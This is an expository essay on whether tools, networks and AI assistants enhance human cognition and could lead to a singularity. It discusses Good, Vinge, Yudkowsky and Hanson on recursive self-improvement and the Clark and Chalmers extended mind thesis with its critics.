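# Human Cognitive Enhancement Through Tools and Networks: Does It Redesign the Mind, and Could It Produce a Singularity?

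## The question and where it comes from

People have long used things outside their heads to help them think, such as written notes, tables of figures, maps and libraries, and in recent decades search engines, computer networks and AI assistants. Human cognitive enhancement through tools and networks means using such aids to increase what people can do intellectually. It is also called intelligence amplification, or IA, in contrast to AI. IA aims to make people more capable rather than to build an independent machine mind that thinks for them.

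Some writers claim that tools and networks redesign the human mind, and that a mind able to redesign itself could keep improving until progress outran anything people can now predict. They call this event the singularity. A more modest claim is that well-equipped people could speed up science as much as AI could. Both claims are modeled on an argument that was originally about machines.

### Good's intelligence explosion

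I. J. Good was a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. Good (1966) opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* by declaring that the survival of man depends on the early construction of such a machine. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought it would leave human intelligence far behind. He argued that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in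 the twentieth century.

The argument leaves open how much better each generation would be than the one before. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made this the central problem of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He asks whether anyone can get sustained returns by reinvesting improvements in thinking into further improvements. He quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who called the key assumption the "proportionality thesis": an increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design.

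Yudkowsky expressed this quantity as a multiplication factor, k, borrowed from reactor physics. In a pile of uranium, k is the average number of new neutrons produced by the fissions each neutron causes. For intelligence, k is the amount of further improvement that each unit of improvement produces. If k stays below 1, the gains shrink each round and the process dies out, but if it stays above 1, they grow each round and the process runs away.

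How fast a chain reaction grows depends on how long each round takes. The first pile to sustain one, in Chicago in December 1942, had a k of 1.0006, and its neutron count doubled every two minutes. The doubling was slow only because a small share of the neutrons came late, from the breakdown of short-lived fission products. If prompt neutrons alone had given the same k, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky used the chain reaction as a simple process to start from, not to claim that minds behave like uranium. The example shows that the size of the return and the length of the cycle are separate questions.

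### Vinge's singularity

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, adopted Good's idea of a runaway and proposed more ways it might start. He presented his essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993, and the *Whole Earth Review* published a slightly changed version that winter. Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Noting that AI enthusiasts had already been promising this for thirty years, he gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

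Vinge used "the Singularity" to mean the point at which greater-than-human intelligence drives progress so fast that earlier models of human affairs fail. He expected such speed by analogy with evolution. Animals adapt, but often no faster than natural selection allows, because every trial has to happen in the real world. Humans can run trials in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would surpass humans roughly as humans surpass other animals, and Vinge saw no reason why it would not create still more intelligent minds, even faster.

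The word was older. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about technology accelerating towards "some essential singularity", beyond which human affairs as people knew them could not continue. Vinge took von Neumann to mean ordinary progress, and used the word differently. For him "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity", and without it the world would get only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

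Vinge also described a glut of powerful hardware without a singularity. In this scenario, nobody automates the design work needed for further hardware improvements, so performance levels off and nothing ever "wakes up". Vinge (1993) wrote in *Technological Singularity*, the magazine version of the essay, that such a period would probably look like a golden age, but would also be an end of progress. In notes for a conference talk, Vinge (2005) considered comparisons for the transition to a singularity, including the printing press, agriculture and fire, and concluded that the rise of humankind within the animal kingdom was perhaps the closest.

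Technical progress does not meet this standard, however fast it is, if ordinary human minds are still driving it.

### Four routes to superhuman intelligence

Good had considered only a machine. Vinge listed four ways in which science might produce a greater-than-human mind:

- Artificial intelligence: people build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Networks: a large computer network, together with its users, "wakes up" as a superhumanly intelligent entity.
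- Interfaces: the link between a person and a computer becomes so intimate that one may reasonably consider the user superhumanly intelligent.
- Biology: researchers find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

All the routes except the biological one depend on better computer hardware, so Vinge relied on its steady improvement to estimate his dates. In 1993 he used the term "intelligence amplification" for work on networks and interfaces. He broadened it in 2005 to include improvements through bioscience, but the narrower sense is more useful for a question about tools.

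On the interface route, Vinge wrote that an observer might reasonably count the *user* as superhuman. He did not write that the user's brain becomes superhuman, so the matter depends partly on where one draws the boundary of the user.

### Vinge's case for amplification

Vinge thought that networks and interfaces were more mundane than AI but could also lead to a singularity. His first reason was that amplification is already under way, though most of its developers don't see it as such. He wrote that every improvement in people's ability to get information and pass it on to others is "in some sense" an increase over natural intelligence. For example, he thought a person with a Ph.D. and a good computer workstation, even one off the network, could probably get the maximum score on any existing written intelligence test. Vinge was treating the person and the computer together as the thing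 whose intelligence had increased.

He also thought amplification was very likely easier than building AI. An AI project has to work out what human minds are and then reproduce all of that in a machine, whereas amplification builds on a working mind, in which the hardest development problems are already solved. He looked to biology for precedents in which something new grows attached to something that already works, though he admitted this was conjectural. The chemist A. G. Cairns-Smith had speculated that biological life began as an adjunct to a more primitive kind of life based on crystal growth, and the biologist Lynn Margulis had argued that mutualism, in which organisms live together to their common benefit, is a great driving force in evolution.

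He recommended several projects. He wanted chess tournaments to admit teams of humans and computers, hoping this would do for amplification what admitting computers had done for AI. He wanted decision-support programs in which the user guides the program as much as the program informs the user, and interfaces that would free people from sitting in front of a computer. He thought software for group work should treat the group as a "combination organism", with shared databases and rules that keep egos away from the task. He also discussed direct links between nerves and electronics.

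The Internet was developing faster than anything else on the list. In the symposium text, Vinge wrote that it might bring on the Singularity before anything else did, a remark he dropped from the magazine version. He believed that the computer systems of the day would already have collapsed under their own complexity without the "group mind" of Usenet, an early network of discussion groups where system administrators helped one another.

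Vinge was not asking anyone to neglect AI research, and he expected advances in AI to find uses in amplification, and vice versa. He had hoped amplification would be safer than AI, but he did not find that it was. He thought amplifying individuals could create "a rather sinister elite" of creatures carrying millions of years of evolved competitiveness, and that a mind built from scratch might turn out more benign. By 2005 he was somewhat more favorable to amplification, suggesting that amplified researchers might at least keep up with events near the edge of the runaway and exert some control over them.

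Vinge's view of which route would lead to a Singularity first also seems to have shifted. Stewart Brand, who hosted a talk by Vinge in 2007, reported in *Non-Singularity scenarios* that Vinge still thought a Singularity within a few decades was the most likely outcome and named artificial intelligences as its driver.

### The argument in four premises

Vinge's remarks on amplification are suggestive and rather scattered. Here is the argument from tools to a singularity, put in order and with the steps he left implicit filled in.

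**Premise 1.** External aids are part of human cognition.

**Premise 2.** Changing those aids therefore redesigns the human mind.

**Premise 3.** A mind that redesigns itself can use each gain to make further gains.

**Premise 4.** These gains would be large and fast enough to produce a singularity, or at least to match what AI does for science.

Premise 1 has a mild reading and a strict one. In notes for a talk to librarians, Vinge (2011) observed that humans, more than any other animal, invent ways to "outsource" cognitive function. Writing outsources memory, and money gives people a single scale for comparing vastly different objects. He looked forward to access to information as swift as natural memory, at which point librarianship might become "a seamless aspect of cognition". On the mild reading, people simply rely heavily on such aids. An aid that supports thinking without being part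 of the mind is called a scaffold. The strict reading is the extended mind thesis, the philosophical position that some things outside the skull are literally parts of a person's mind.

The "therefore" in Premise 2 depends on the strict reading. If a notebook is part of somebody's mind, then replacing it with a better one replaces part of that mind. But replacing a part is not enough for a redesign, which is a change to the processes by which a mind thinks, rather than to what it knows or has at hand. Somebody who learns to multiply on paper, column by column, has a new procedure and is at least a candidate for redesign, while looking up the population of Peru only adds a fact.

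Yudkowsky's argument for an intelligence explosion in machines shows why redesign would matter so much. He argues that people could use the gains from agriculture, science and computers to make further gains, but not to give themselves larger brains, faster neurons or better low-level algorithms in their neural circuitry. An AI could make the equivalent changes to itself, so its growth should be much steeper than humanity's has been. Anyone who argues that tools could produce a similar runaway must hold that tools can improve how people's minds work without directly altering their neurons.

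Premise 3 is Good's step with his machine replaced by a human and their tools. Recursive improvement is improvement that raises the ability to make further improvements. The engineer Douglas Engelbart worked on this principle in the 1960s, when he had his laboratory build computer tools that it could use to build better ones. The premise is only that this loop exists, and it does not include a value for k.

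That is left to Premise 4, which concerns how much each round of improvement yields, how long a round takes and how far the process goes before it meets a limit. The singularity also raises a question about the kind of improvement, since Vinge distinguished minds that are merely faster ("weak superhumanity") from minds that are better in some deeper way.

### Two conclusions to keep apart

Premise 4 joins two very different claims with an "or". Yudkowsky warns against treating the two, an intelligence explosion and a general economic or technological speed-up, as the same thesis. His example is a model by the economist Robin Hanson in which computers running emulations of scanned human brains substitute for skilled workers. The world economy in that model doubles in months, even though the model contains no agent smarter than any existing human.

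Suppose that better tools bring one unit of improvement and that each unit brings a further 0.9, so k is 0.9. Later rounds add 0.9, then 0.81, then about 0.73, and the total levels off at 1/(1 − k), or ten times the original gain. That could transform research without runaway growth. A k above 1 does not guarantee a singularity either. Yudkowsky describes a position, which he attributes loosely to Hanson, that the world economy's roughly exponential growth over many decades already amounts to a k slightly above 1.

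The claim about science therefore needs its own measure, research productivity, which is the rate of progress per unit of research effort. It also requires comparing two kinds of researcher. An augmented scientist is a human researcher who works with tools, including AI, and remains part of every project. An automated researcher is an AI system that carries out research with no human doing any of the work. Because a better AI model may help both, the comparison should be between how much each gains.

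The two conclusions also depend on different premises. A tool that doubles a laboratory's output does so whether it is part of the scientists' minds or only a scaffold for them, so the claim about science could be true even if Premises 1 and 2 are false. A singularity in Vinge's sense, however, requires a greater-than-human mind. A person and their tools might together qualify as one if the tools are part of the mind, but otherwise the person still has only an ordinary human mind, however good the tools are.

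## The extended mind: when a tool is part of thinking

The best-known argument that tools can be part of a mind comes from *The extended mind*, a paper by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers (1998). They argued that some of people's thought processes, and even some of their beliefs, lie partly outside their heads. On their view, a notebook can be part of someone's mind in the same sense that a region of the brain is.

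### From Tetris to Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers began with the computer game Tetris, in which the player fits falling shapes into slots. A player can turn a shape in imagination or press a button that turns it on the screen. Clark and Chalmers cite measurements by David Kirsh and Paul Maglio, in which turning a shape 90 degrees took about 1,000 milliseconds in the head and about 300 with the button, including 200 to select the button. Kirsh and Maglio also had evidence that players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, not just to move it into place.

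Clark and Chalmers then imagined a player with a neural implant that rotates shapes as fast as the button does. They thought the implant's work would clearly count as part of the player's thinking. The button does the same computation, and the only evident difference is that it lies outside the skull. That difference can't settle the matter, because the dispute is about whether the mind ends at the skull. They generalized this argument into what is now called the parity principle, which holds that if a part of the world does something people would readily count as part of a cognitive process if it happened in the head, then that part of the world is part of the cognitive process.

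They called the view "active externalism" because the external object plays an active part during the task. Earlier philosophers had argued that what a person means by a word such as "water" depends on that person's surroundings and history. In the Tetris case, the history is irrelevant. The player and the button affect each other from moment to moment, and removing the button lowers the player's performance much as brain damage might.

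Clark and Chalmers added a second example for readers who accept this about mental processes but still think that beliefs stay in the head. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address and goes to 53rd Street. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she called it to mind. Clark and Chalmers argued that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry guides his actions as Inga's memory guides hers. On their view, if he had mistakenly written "51st Street", he would have believed that instead, even if nothing inside his skull were different.

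They thought people ought to use the word "belief" this way because it makes for better explanations, but they did not claim that people ordinarily do. If we say instead that Otto believes only that the address is in his notebook, and that he learns the address each time he looks, we have to mention the notebook when explaining nearly everything he does. They thought this was as pointless as explaining Inga's actions by her beliefs about her own memory.

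Not everything a person can look up qualifies. Clark remarked elsewhere that nobody should credit him with knowing all the facts in an encyclopedia because he pays the installments and keeps it in his garage. The 1998 paper picks out four features of Otto's case:

- **Constancy.** Otto always has the notebook, and he rarely acts on such matters without consulting it.
- **Easy access.** He can get the information directly and without difficulty.
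- **Automatic trust.** He accepts what he reads there as soon as he reads it.
- **Past endorsement.** He consciously accepted the information at some earlier time, and it is in the notebook because he did.

Clark and Chalmers thought constancy, access and trust were crucial. They were unsure whether past endorsement was necessary, since a person might acquire a belief through subliminal perception or memory tampering without ever consciously accepting it.

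### Four tools against the conditions

| Tool | Constantly available? | Easy to access? | Automatically trusted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Otto's notebook | Yes, with short interruptions | Yes | Yes |
| Phone | Yes for saved notes; online material needs a connection | Yes for a well-kept note | Yes for the owner's own notes |
| Web search | Only with a connection | Yes for a simple fact, no for one buried in a long page | Depends on the user and the subject |
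| AI assistant | Usually only with a connection | Yes for most questions | For some users, though often unwisely |

Otto's notebook meets the conditions because Clark and Chalmers derived them from it. He can't read it in the shower or in the dark, but that doesn't disqualify it, since Inga can't consult her memory while she is asleep and she still has her beliefs then. Most people's notebooks meet the conditions less fully. Someone who often answers "I don't know" without looking is not using a notebook as Otto does, and a tourist who opens a guidebook once has no standing belief in its contents.

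Smart (2017) observed in *Extended Cognition and the Internet* that a phone is about as portable as Otto's notebook but often fetches information from elsewhere, whereas the notebook contains it. If the connection fails, the owner still has the phone but cannot reach the information. Smart concluded that the information has to be available, whatever happens to the device. A person might reach the same entry through a phone, a desktop computer or a wearable device, so constant access to any one of them hardly matters. He also doubted that constancy was a separate condition from access. A note that the owner wrote and saved on the phone itself passes every test, including past endorsement.

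Web search is harder to classify. In 1998 Clark and Chalmers expected the Internet to fail several of their criteria, except perhaps for somebody unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting. Many people now fit that description. How easily they can find a fact depends on where it is. Ludwig (2014), in *Extended cognition and the explosion of knowledge*, pointed out that a regular reader of Wikipedia knows to look for Charles Darwin's year of birth in the first sentence of the article on him. The same reader would have to search the article to learn that Darwin became Secretary of the Geological Society in 1838, and Ludwig agreed that this fact is not accessible enough to qualify. Smart doubted that even the birth date qualifies, because edits and different screens can move a fact around a page. But he also reported that when he asked Siri, Apple's voice assistant, when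 Darwin was born, he got the date almost immediately. Poor access is a fault of particular interfaces, and engineers can fix it.

The trust condition is more troublesome. Clark thought that Google failed it because people evaluate what they find online in a way they do not evaluate their own memories. Smart replied that researchers would have to check whether people are really that careful. He added that the condition cannot forbid all checking, since the brain automatically checks its own memories, and Clark accepts such checks for the notebook too. Oddly, the condition makes a gullible searcher a better candidate for an extended mind than a careful one, since it helps to determine what a person believes, not whether those beliefs are true.

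An AI assistant that composes its own answers makes information very easy to access, because it replies directly to the user's question and there is no page to scroll through. Otto, however, could believe that the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked because the address was already in his notebook. An assistant's answer does not exist until somebody asks for it, it may be different the next time, and the user cannot have endorsed it in the past.

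This does not by itself rule assistants out, because human remembering is also partly construction. Smart quotes the philosopher Kourken Michaelian, who argues that the brain builds its records as it stores and retrieves them, and that further processes then determine whether the result is accepted. If an assistant gave the same correct address for the museum every time, it could do for Otto what his notebook does, at least for that address.

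Asking for a plan or an original argument is different, because the assistant isn't returning something the user already believed. This is closer to the Tetris button. Working out the plan in one's head would count as thinking, so the parity principle seems to make the assistant's work part of the user's thinking. That work also need not resemble anything the brain does. *Situating Machine Intelligence Within the Cognitive Ecology of the Internet* cites Clark and the philosopher Robert Wilson for the idea that the inner and outer contributions to a process can be very different in nature and still closely integrated.

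But a Tetris player directs every turn and sees the result at once, whereas the user of an AI assistant may type one sentence and get back several pages of reasoning that they could not have produced and may not be able to follow. *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence* (Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo, 2024) introduced the concept of "generative midtended cognition" for cases like this, which lie between creation that a person steers from within and extended processes that draw on things outside the body. For example, a writer who accepts a suggested ending to a sentence has neither composed that ending nor just looked it up.

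### Who is extending whom?

Clark has since helped to test the thesis on a language model. For *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) built Digital Andy, a system that answers questions about Clark's philosophy. They put 58 of his publications, nearly a million words, into a database. When a user types a question, an app finds the passages closest to it in meaning and sends both the question and the passages to a GPT model. The researchers then asked whether the database plays the same role for the model as the notebook does for Otto. The question concerns extending a machine, but the two difficulties they found also arise for people who use AI assistants.

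One difficulty is that the database partly duplicates what the model learned in training. When Smart and his co-authors switched it off and told the model to impersonate Clark, it still answered some questions reasonably well, so it must have already picked up some of his ideas. Otto, presumably, does not also have the museum's address in his head. Smart's team decided that this overlap was harmless. Inga might use a notebook even though she remembers the address, and someone who can multiply 777 by 999 mentally may still reach for paper. The test is whether the person or the model really uses the external information. With the database on, Digital Andy connected a puzzle called the Dark Room Problem to Clark's work on prediction in the brain, and without it the model missed the connection.

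The other difficulty is agency. Otto decides to open his notebook because he wants to go to the museum. Digital Andy makes no such decision, since the app searches the database, passes the results to the model and collects the reply. One could as easily call the model part of the app's extended system as call the app part of the model's. Smart and colleagues concluded that Digital Andy is not an extended AI system, though they did not consider the question completely settled.

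A person who asks an AI assistant a question and acts on the reply is in Otto's position. The case is less clear when the assistant carries out a long task and asks the person only for a password or an approval, because the person is then a resource for a machine process. Smart calls this general possibility "human-extended machine cognition". Anyone who argues that AI assistants enhance *human* minds has to show that the assistant is extending the person's thinking, and not the reverse.

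### A part of thinking, or only a cause of it

The most persistent critics of the thesis have been the philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa. Their *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* opens with a riddle: Why did the pencil think that 2 + 2 = 4? Clark's answer, they suggest, would be that it was coupled to the mathematician. They object that an object's connection to a thinker shows nothing about what goes on inside the object. Coffee, for example, affects people's thinking without being part of it. They call the mistake the "coupling-constitution fallacy" because it confuses what influences a process with what makes it up. In *The coupling-constitution fallacy revisited*, Aizawa wrote that most people in the debate now recognize the fallacy in its simplest form, but that supporters of extended cognition still underestimate how often it appears in their own literature.

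The riddle is easy to answer, because nobody has to say that the pencil thinks. A single neuron does not think that 2 + 2 = 4 either, though it may belong to a system that does. The case for Otto's notebook also rests on more than a connection, because its entries guide his actions as Inga's memories guide hers, and coffee does not do that. In *Cognitive Spread*, Zed Adams and Chauncey Maher also deny that the main argument commits the fallacy, but they think the critics have raised a real question about when cognition spreads across a closely connected system. They answer that the system as a whole must take responsibility for what it does with meanings. A user who passes on an assistant's answer without being able to judge it would be a doubtful case.

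The disagreement is over whether playing the same role is enough to make something part of a mind. Some critics say that ink on a page has meaning only because people read it, whereas brain states have meaning in their own right. If so, Otto's notebook and Inga's memory differ in a way that matters, however similar their effects. Under the parity principle, we treat what is inside the head and what is outside it equally, so people who start from different convictions about the notebook will reach opposite conclusions. Someone who is certain that a notebook is not part of a mind could conclude that a chip in the brain holding the same text is not part of one either.

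The philosophers Robert Rupert and Kim Sterelny have defended the more cautious view that tools are only scaffolds for thinking, even if people depend on them so heavily that no account of human thinking could leave them out. On this view, Otto wants to go to the museum and believes that his notebook contains the address, but he believes that the museum is on 53rd Street only after he reads it there. Philosophers often call this view "embedded" cognition. Both approaches can be useful in the same study. *The Cognitive Ecology of the Internet*, by Smart, Heersmink and Clowes, analyzes the Internet first as an aid to thinking and then as an extension of it.

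Clark and Chalmers object that the scaffold account adds a needless step. This is fairly convincing for Otto, who consults his notebook all day, but much less so for a commuter who only sometimes checks the train times on a phone. The extra step is needed in the commuter's case, because predicting what they will do requires knowing whether they will check.

Clark and Chalmers argued that a tool must be reliably connected to a person to be part of their thinking, but that the connection does not have to be permanent or internal. They imagined people in the distant future plugging an extra memory module into the brain when they needed it, and argued that the module's work would be cognitive for as long as it was plugged in. They still saw some merit in the view that a person's real mind is only what they can take anywhere, and agreed that these portable abilities are worth studying in their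 own right.

### Does everyone with a phone know almost everything?

Ludwig showed how hard it is to count Otto's notebook as part of his mind without also counting the Internet. Suppose Otto buys a phone, finds the museum's address faster on Google than in his notebook, and throws the notebook away. It would be strange to say that he has forgotten the address because he switched to a better way of finding it. But he can find the address of nearly every other major museum on Google just as quickly, so he has the same claim to know those addresses.

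Ludwig's second character, Laura, checks basic facts on Wikipedia so habitually that she hardly notices doing it. Her access to dates of birth, populations and geographical coordinates is constant and easy, and she trusts what she finds. By those three conditions, she already has millions of beliefs, including beliefs about the birth dates of politicians she has never heard of. Ludwig called this an "explosion of knowledge".

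Requiring past endorsement seems to block this result, because Laura never accepted those facts or put them on Wikipedia. Ludwig therefore changed the example so that Laura edits Wikipedia, updating hundreds of articles at a time without remembering which ones. Suppose she has updated the population of Tijuana but not that of Guadalajara. If past endorsement is necessary, she knows the first figure but not the second, even though she would look up both in the same way, with the same confidence, and could not tell you which she had edited. Ludwig argued that Clark and Chalmers could not make a belief depend on this purely historical difference, because they had based active externalism on what happens in the here and now.

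A supporter of the extended mind might accept the result about Laura anyway, but Ludwig thought this would replace one arbitrary boundary, the skull, with another. He also examined other criteria, including Mark Rowlands's requirement that a process properly belong to the person. Each either admitted both Wikipedia and Otto's notebook or excluded both.

Otto's notebook is in his hand and Wikipedia's servers may be on the other side of the world, but distance by itself does not seem to disqualify something from being part of a mind. Smart adapted a thought experiment of Daniel Dennett's in which surgeons move somebody's hippocampus, a part of the brain important for memory, to a jar on another continent and connect it to the rest of the brain over the Internet. If the person went on remembering as before, most people would probably still count the hippocampus as part of that person's mind.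 Smart also considered a rule that only things in direct contact with a person's senses or movements can be part of the person's mind. This would stop the explosion, but it might also rule out every extension through the Internet.

Critics can treat the explosion as proof that the thesis is absurd. Ludwig suggested that it might not be so absurd if we separate knowing facts from understanding them. Laura may know hundreds of figures about Mexico without understanding why its population changes. The explanations may be online too, but she would need too much time and effort to find and digest them, so they fail the access condition. Even saying that she knows the figures may be too generous. *Digitally extended knowledge* notes that philosophers widely regard knowledge as a cognitive achievement, which makes a sudden expansion of knowledge harder to accept than an expansion of belief. People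 are also poor judges of what they know. Cardiff University's *What is Google Doing to Us?* describes experiments in which searching online led people to mistake access to information for their own knowledge.

Ludwig wrote before AI assistants could explain Mexico's demographics in a paragraph and answer questions about it. These assistants remove much of the time and effort that his distinction relied on, but Laura still has to follow the explanation and be able to use it. Even rapid growth in available facts or explanations is therefore not yet an increase in intelligence. Rivera-Novoa and Duarte Arias (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Extended Cognition in Science Learning Contexts*, warn that generative AI may reduce students' own cognitive activity, which understanding seems to require.

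### Measuring the person and the tool together

Researchers can study enhancement without deciding where the mind ends, by treating the person and the tool as a single unit and measuring what they achieve together. *Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI* contrasts theories of the extended mind, which concern what belongs to one individual's cognitive system, with work on "distributed cognition", which examines how people, objects and established practices share a task. Vinge considered the person and tool as a unit when he predicted that a Ph.D. with a good workstation would get top marks on intelligence tests.

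The approach has its own problem, which came up in a 2008 online discussion of Engelbart's tools. One participant imagined someone taking an IQ test with a hidden mobile phone linked to a workshop of paid test-solvers in India. The score would probably be impressive, especially next to a caveman's, and the participant took this as evidence that technology had already raised human intelligence enormously. Another objected that this compared one human with a team. The first replied that the caveman had the same rules, since he also had to complete the test within an hour and hand it in.

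Somebody else pointed out that it depended on the test. Paid solvers could easily answer vocabulary and simple arithmetic questions. Raven's matrices, in which the test-taker works out the missing piece of a visual pattern, would be harder because many of the answers are not online. The solvers would need a very bright person among them, and then the test would be measuring that person.

The score is still real despite this objection, and a client who only needs correct answers has no reason to care who worked them out. But the solvers could have earned the same score without the test-taker, so the phone moved ability rather than creating it. A fair test of enhancement compares the whole system with its best part working alone. The Tetris player passes this test because the player does better with the button than without it, and the button does nothing by itself. The same comparison applies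 to someone using an AI assistant, even if no hidden team of people is involved. If the assistant would have scored as well alone, the person has gained access to a good score but added nothing to it.

Moving the boundary of the mind would not change any of this. Clark and Chalmers allowed that other people, such as a partner in an unusually interdependent couple, a secretary or an accountant, could be part of a person's mind, given enough trust, reliance and accessibility. If the test-taker had depended on the same solvers for years and accepted everything they said, the solvers might count as part of the test-taker's extended mind, but they would still be doing the same work and getting the same score.

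Whether students should use technology in exams depends on what the exam is meant to measure. Heersmink (2018) discusses the philosopher Michael Wheeler's argument that schools should concentrate on educating extended cognitive systems, meaning students together with their tools, and so should allow technology in exams. This makes sense if the exam is meant to predict what students will do with their usual equipment, but less sense if it is meant to show what they understand or how they would manage when the equipment gives wrong answers.

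Premise 1 is plainly true on its mild reading, since people rely on external aids for much of their thinking. The strict reading is defensible for tools used as Otto uses his notebook, though critics have reasonable grounds for rejecting even that case. Web searches and AI assistants meet the conditions only for some users and some kinds of question. But even if Clark and Chalmers are entirely right, that doesn't settle how much a tool adds to what a person can do. Otto's notebook is their best example of an extended mind, but it gives him a memory at best about as good as Inga's. A supercomputer that a scientist uses twice a year is not part of the scientist's mind on any of their conditions, yet it may make possible calculations that no unaided person could finish in a lifetime.

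## Redesign: which changes reach the way a mind works

Suppose Otto replaces his notebook with one that has twice as many pages. If the notebook is part of his mind, he has replaced part of his mind, but he still thinks as he did before. He looks things up and acts on them, and can now store more. So Premise 2, that changing people's external aids redesigns their minds, can't be true of every change. It needs a criterion for which changes affect how a mind thinks.

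### Yudkowsky's five levels

Yudkowsky, in *Recursion, Magic* (2008), offered one during a debate with Hanson that the two carried on through blog posts and comments. Hanson had suggested Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse, as a person who might have taken over the world by using tools to make better tools. Yudkowsky asked his readers to imagine that each click of the mouse had raised Engelbart's IQ by one point. He thought that this would have been a very different situation from the real one, and he used five levels to explain why:

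1. **Metacognitive.** Evolution, which produced the wiring patterns of human brains and the rules by which they develop.
2. **Cognitive.** The brain's own algorithms, which people use without knowing how they work.
3. **Metaknowledge.** Methods for using one's brain, such as science. A scientist knows when to look for a new hypothesis, but the brain's algorithms still have to come up with it.
4. **Knowledge.** For example, how gravity works, or how much weight steel can support.
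5. **Object level.** Particular problems, such as building a bridge.

He called this a causal tree with evolution at the root, and held that changes nearer the root have larger effects because they affect every level that follows. His bridge example can illustrate this. A more accurate figure for the strength of steel helps people who build with steel. A better method of testing materials gives them that figure and many others. A better memory would help them with nearly everything they do, including devising that method.

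Yudkowsky's main evidence for the power of the brain's algorithms is the difference between humans and chimpanzees. The human brain is only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, and the prefrontal cortex about six times. Building a human brain does not seem to take a thousand times as many genes as building a chimpanzee's. Yet nobody can explain to a chimpanzee that Paris is the capital of France. Yudkowsky thought that people underrate these algorithms because most of what the algorithms do is hidden from introspection, and because everyone they meet has much the same ones.

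He restated the levels that December in *Recursive Self-Improvement*, where he treated human cognition as roughly constant over the last ten thousand years. Farming and science had sped up progress in that time, but neither had rewritten anyone's neural circuitry. He considered the economic historian Gregory Clark's suggestion that some populations evolved more industrious habits between 1200 and 1800. Even if they did, he replied, this would only have adjusted a few small parameters, nothing like the difference between a chimpanzee and a human.

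Unlike people so far, an AI might be able to redesign part of its own mind by solving a programming problem. Suppose its programmers ask it to write a better algorithm than X for storing and retrieving memories, and the AI uses X for its own memory. If it finds one, it can install the new algorithm in itself and tackle the next problem with a better memory.

Yudkowsky compared this to a bond. If the owner spends the interest each year, the total interest received grows in a straight line, y = m·t. If the owner reinvests the interest in more bonds, the investment grows at a rate proportional to its size, dy/dt = m·y, which gives an exponential curve, y = e^(mt). He did not think anyone could describe a self-improving AI by solving equations like these. He used them to explain why he would not extend a trend from a period without the feedback into a period with it.

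### Why single out mental architecture?

Hanson did not see why changes to the mind's architecture deserved a special name. In a comment on *Recursion, Magic*, he wrote that many important innovations let people deliberately change something they had inherited and previously had to accept more or less as it was, which gave them more ways to improve everything else. "Why aren't all these changes 'recursive'?" he asked. He noted that such changes could in principle raise the rate of growth, though that rate has changed very rarely.

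Farming fits his description well. People who farm can change their food supply on purpose, and the surplus supports toolmakers, who make better plows. This loop of improvement could start without any change to people's neurons.

Yudkowsky replied that inventing agriculture to support more professional inventors was different from rewriting one's own source code. He said people had to accept this distinction before arguing about whether the two would turn out similar in practice. He suspected that some people applied the phrase "recursive self-improvement" to humanity because it sounded flattering.

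Hanson answered that almost any new thing can be described either as unprecedented or as another case of something familiar, depending on which abstractions are emphasized. Growth through one channel had opened up further channels before, and he asked how similar those cases were to an AI that gets smarter and so finds better ways to change its architecture. Yudkowsky thought it was a weak response to use an abstraction too coarse to include the new feedback loop and then extrapolate from times when the loop was absent. He compared this to predicting how a bird will fly above the atmosphere from how it flies inside it.

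I think this leaves the distinction between the levels standing but weakens the ranking.

 

A change nearer the root can affect more of what lies beneath it, but its position doesn't determine how large its effect is. Farming transformed human life even though it is at the bottom of the tree, while a gene variant that made recall one percent faster would be near the top and might have no noticeable effect. Yudkowsky's examples also support this. A compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code, might make itself 50% faster by running on its own source code, but it could do so only once. Eurisko, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1980s, could modify the rules by which it modified its rules, but it still ran out of improvements.

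Lenat concluded from Eurisko that architecture is overrated and that AI systems learn slowly mainly because they know so little. Hanson found this plausible and said it would make a runaway through better architecture less likely. In 2010 he added that minds, like cities, have a great many interdependent parts. Nobody understands a city well enough to redesign it all at once for a vast gain, so cities mostly improve one detail at a time, and he expected the same of minds. One of Yudkowsky's later critics, in *3rd discussion*, likewise objected that his claims about recursive self-improvement relied on a single powerful abstraction, and that such abstractions become far messier when applied to the real world.

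### What has stayed constant

Readers of *Recursive Self-Improvement* questioned whether human brains have been constant. One pointed out that people who are blind from birth and read braille devote more of the brain to their fingers. Yudkowsky replied that by "constant brains" he meant brains whose algorithms for adapting stay constant, such as those that rewire the brain in response to reward, even if the connections change.

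This reply makes Yudkowsky's claim easier to defend but also narrower. All learning changes connections in the brain, so if that were enough for a redesign, learning the population of Peru would count as one. But if only a change to the learning algorithms counts, a person could acquire a whole new way of thinking and Yudkowsky could still call the brain constant.

Another reader wanted to count a person and their machines as one entity that does some of its processing outside the neurons. On that view, humans have been improving themselves for as long as they have had tools. This is the strict reading of Premise 1 again, and it does not help much here, because even if the machines are part of the person, someone still has to show that adding them changed how the person thinks. Otto's thicker notebook, for example, did not change how he thinks.

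A third reader remarked that people can copy knowledge from one another but not cognition. We would expect roughly this from Yudkowsky's division between the brain's algorithms and everything below them, but some psychologists think the remark is false.

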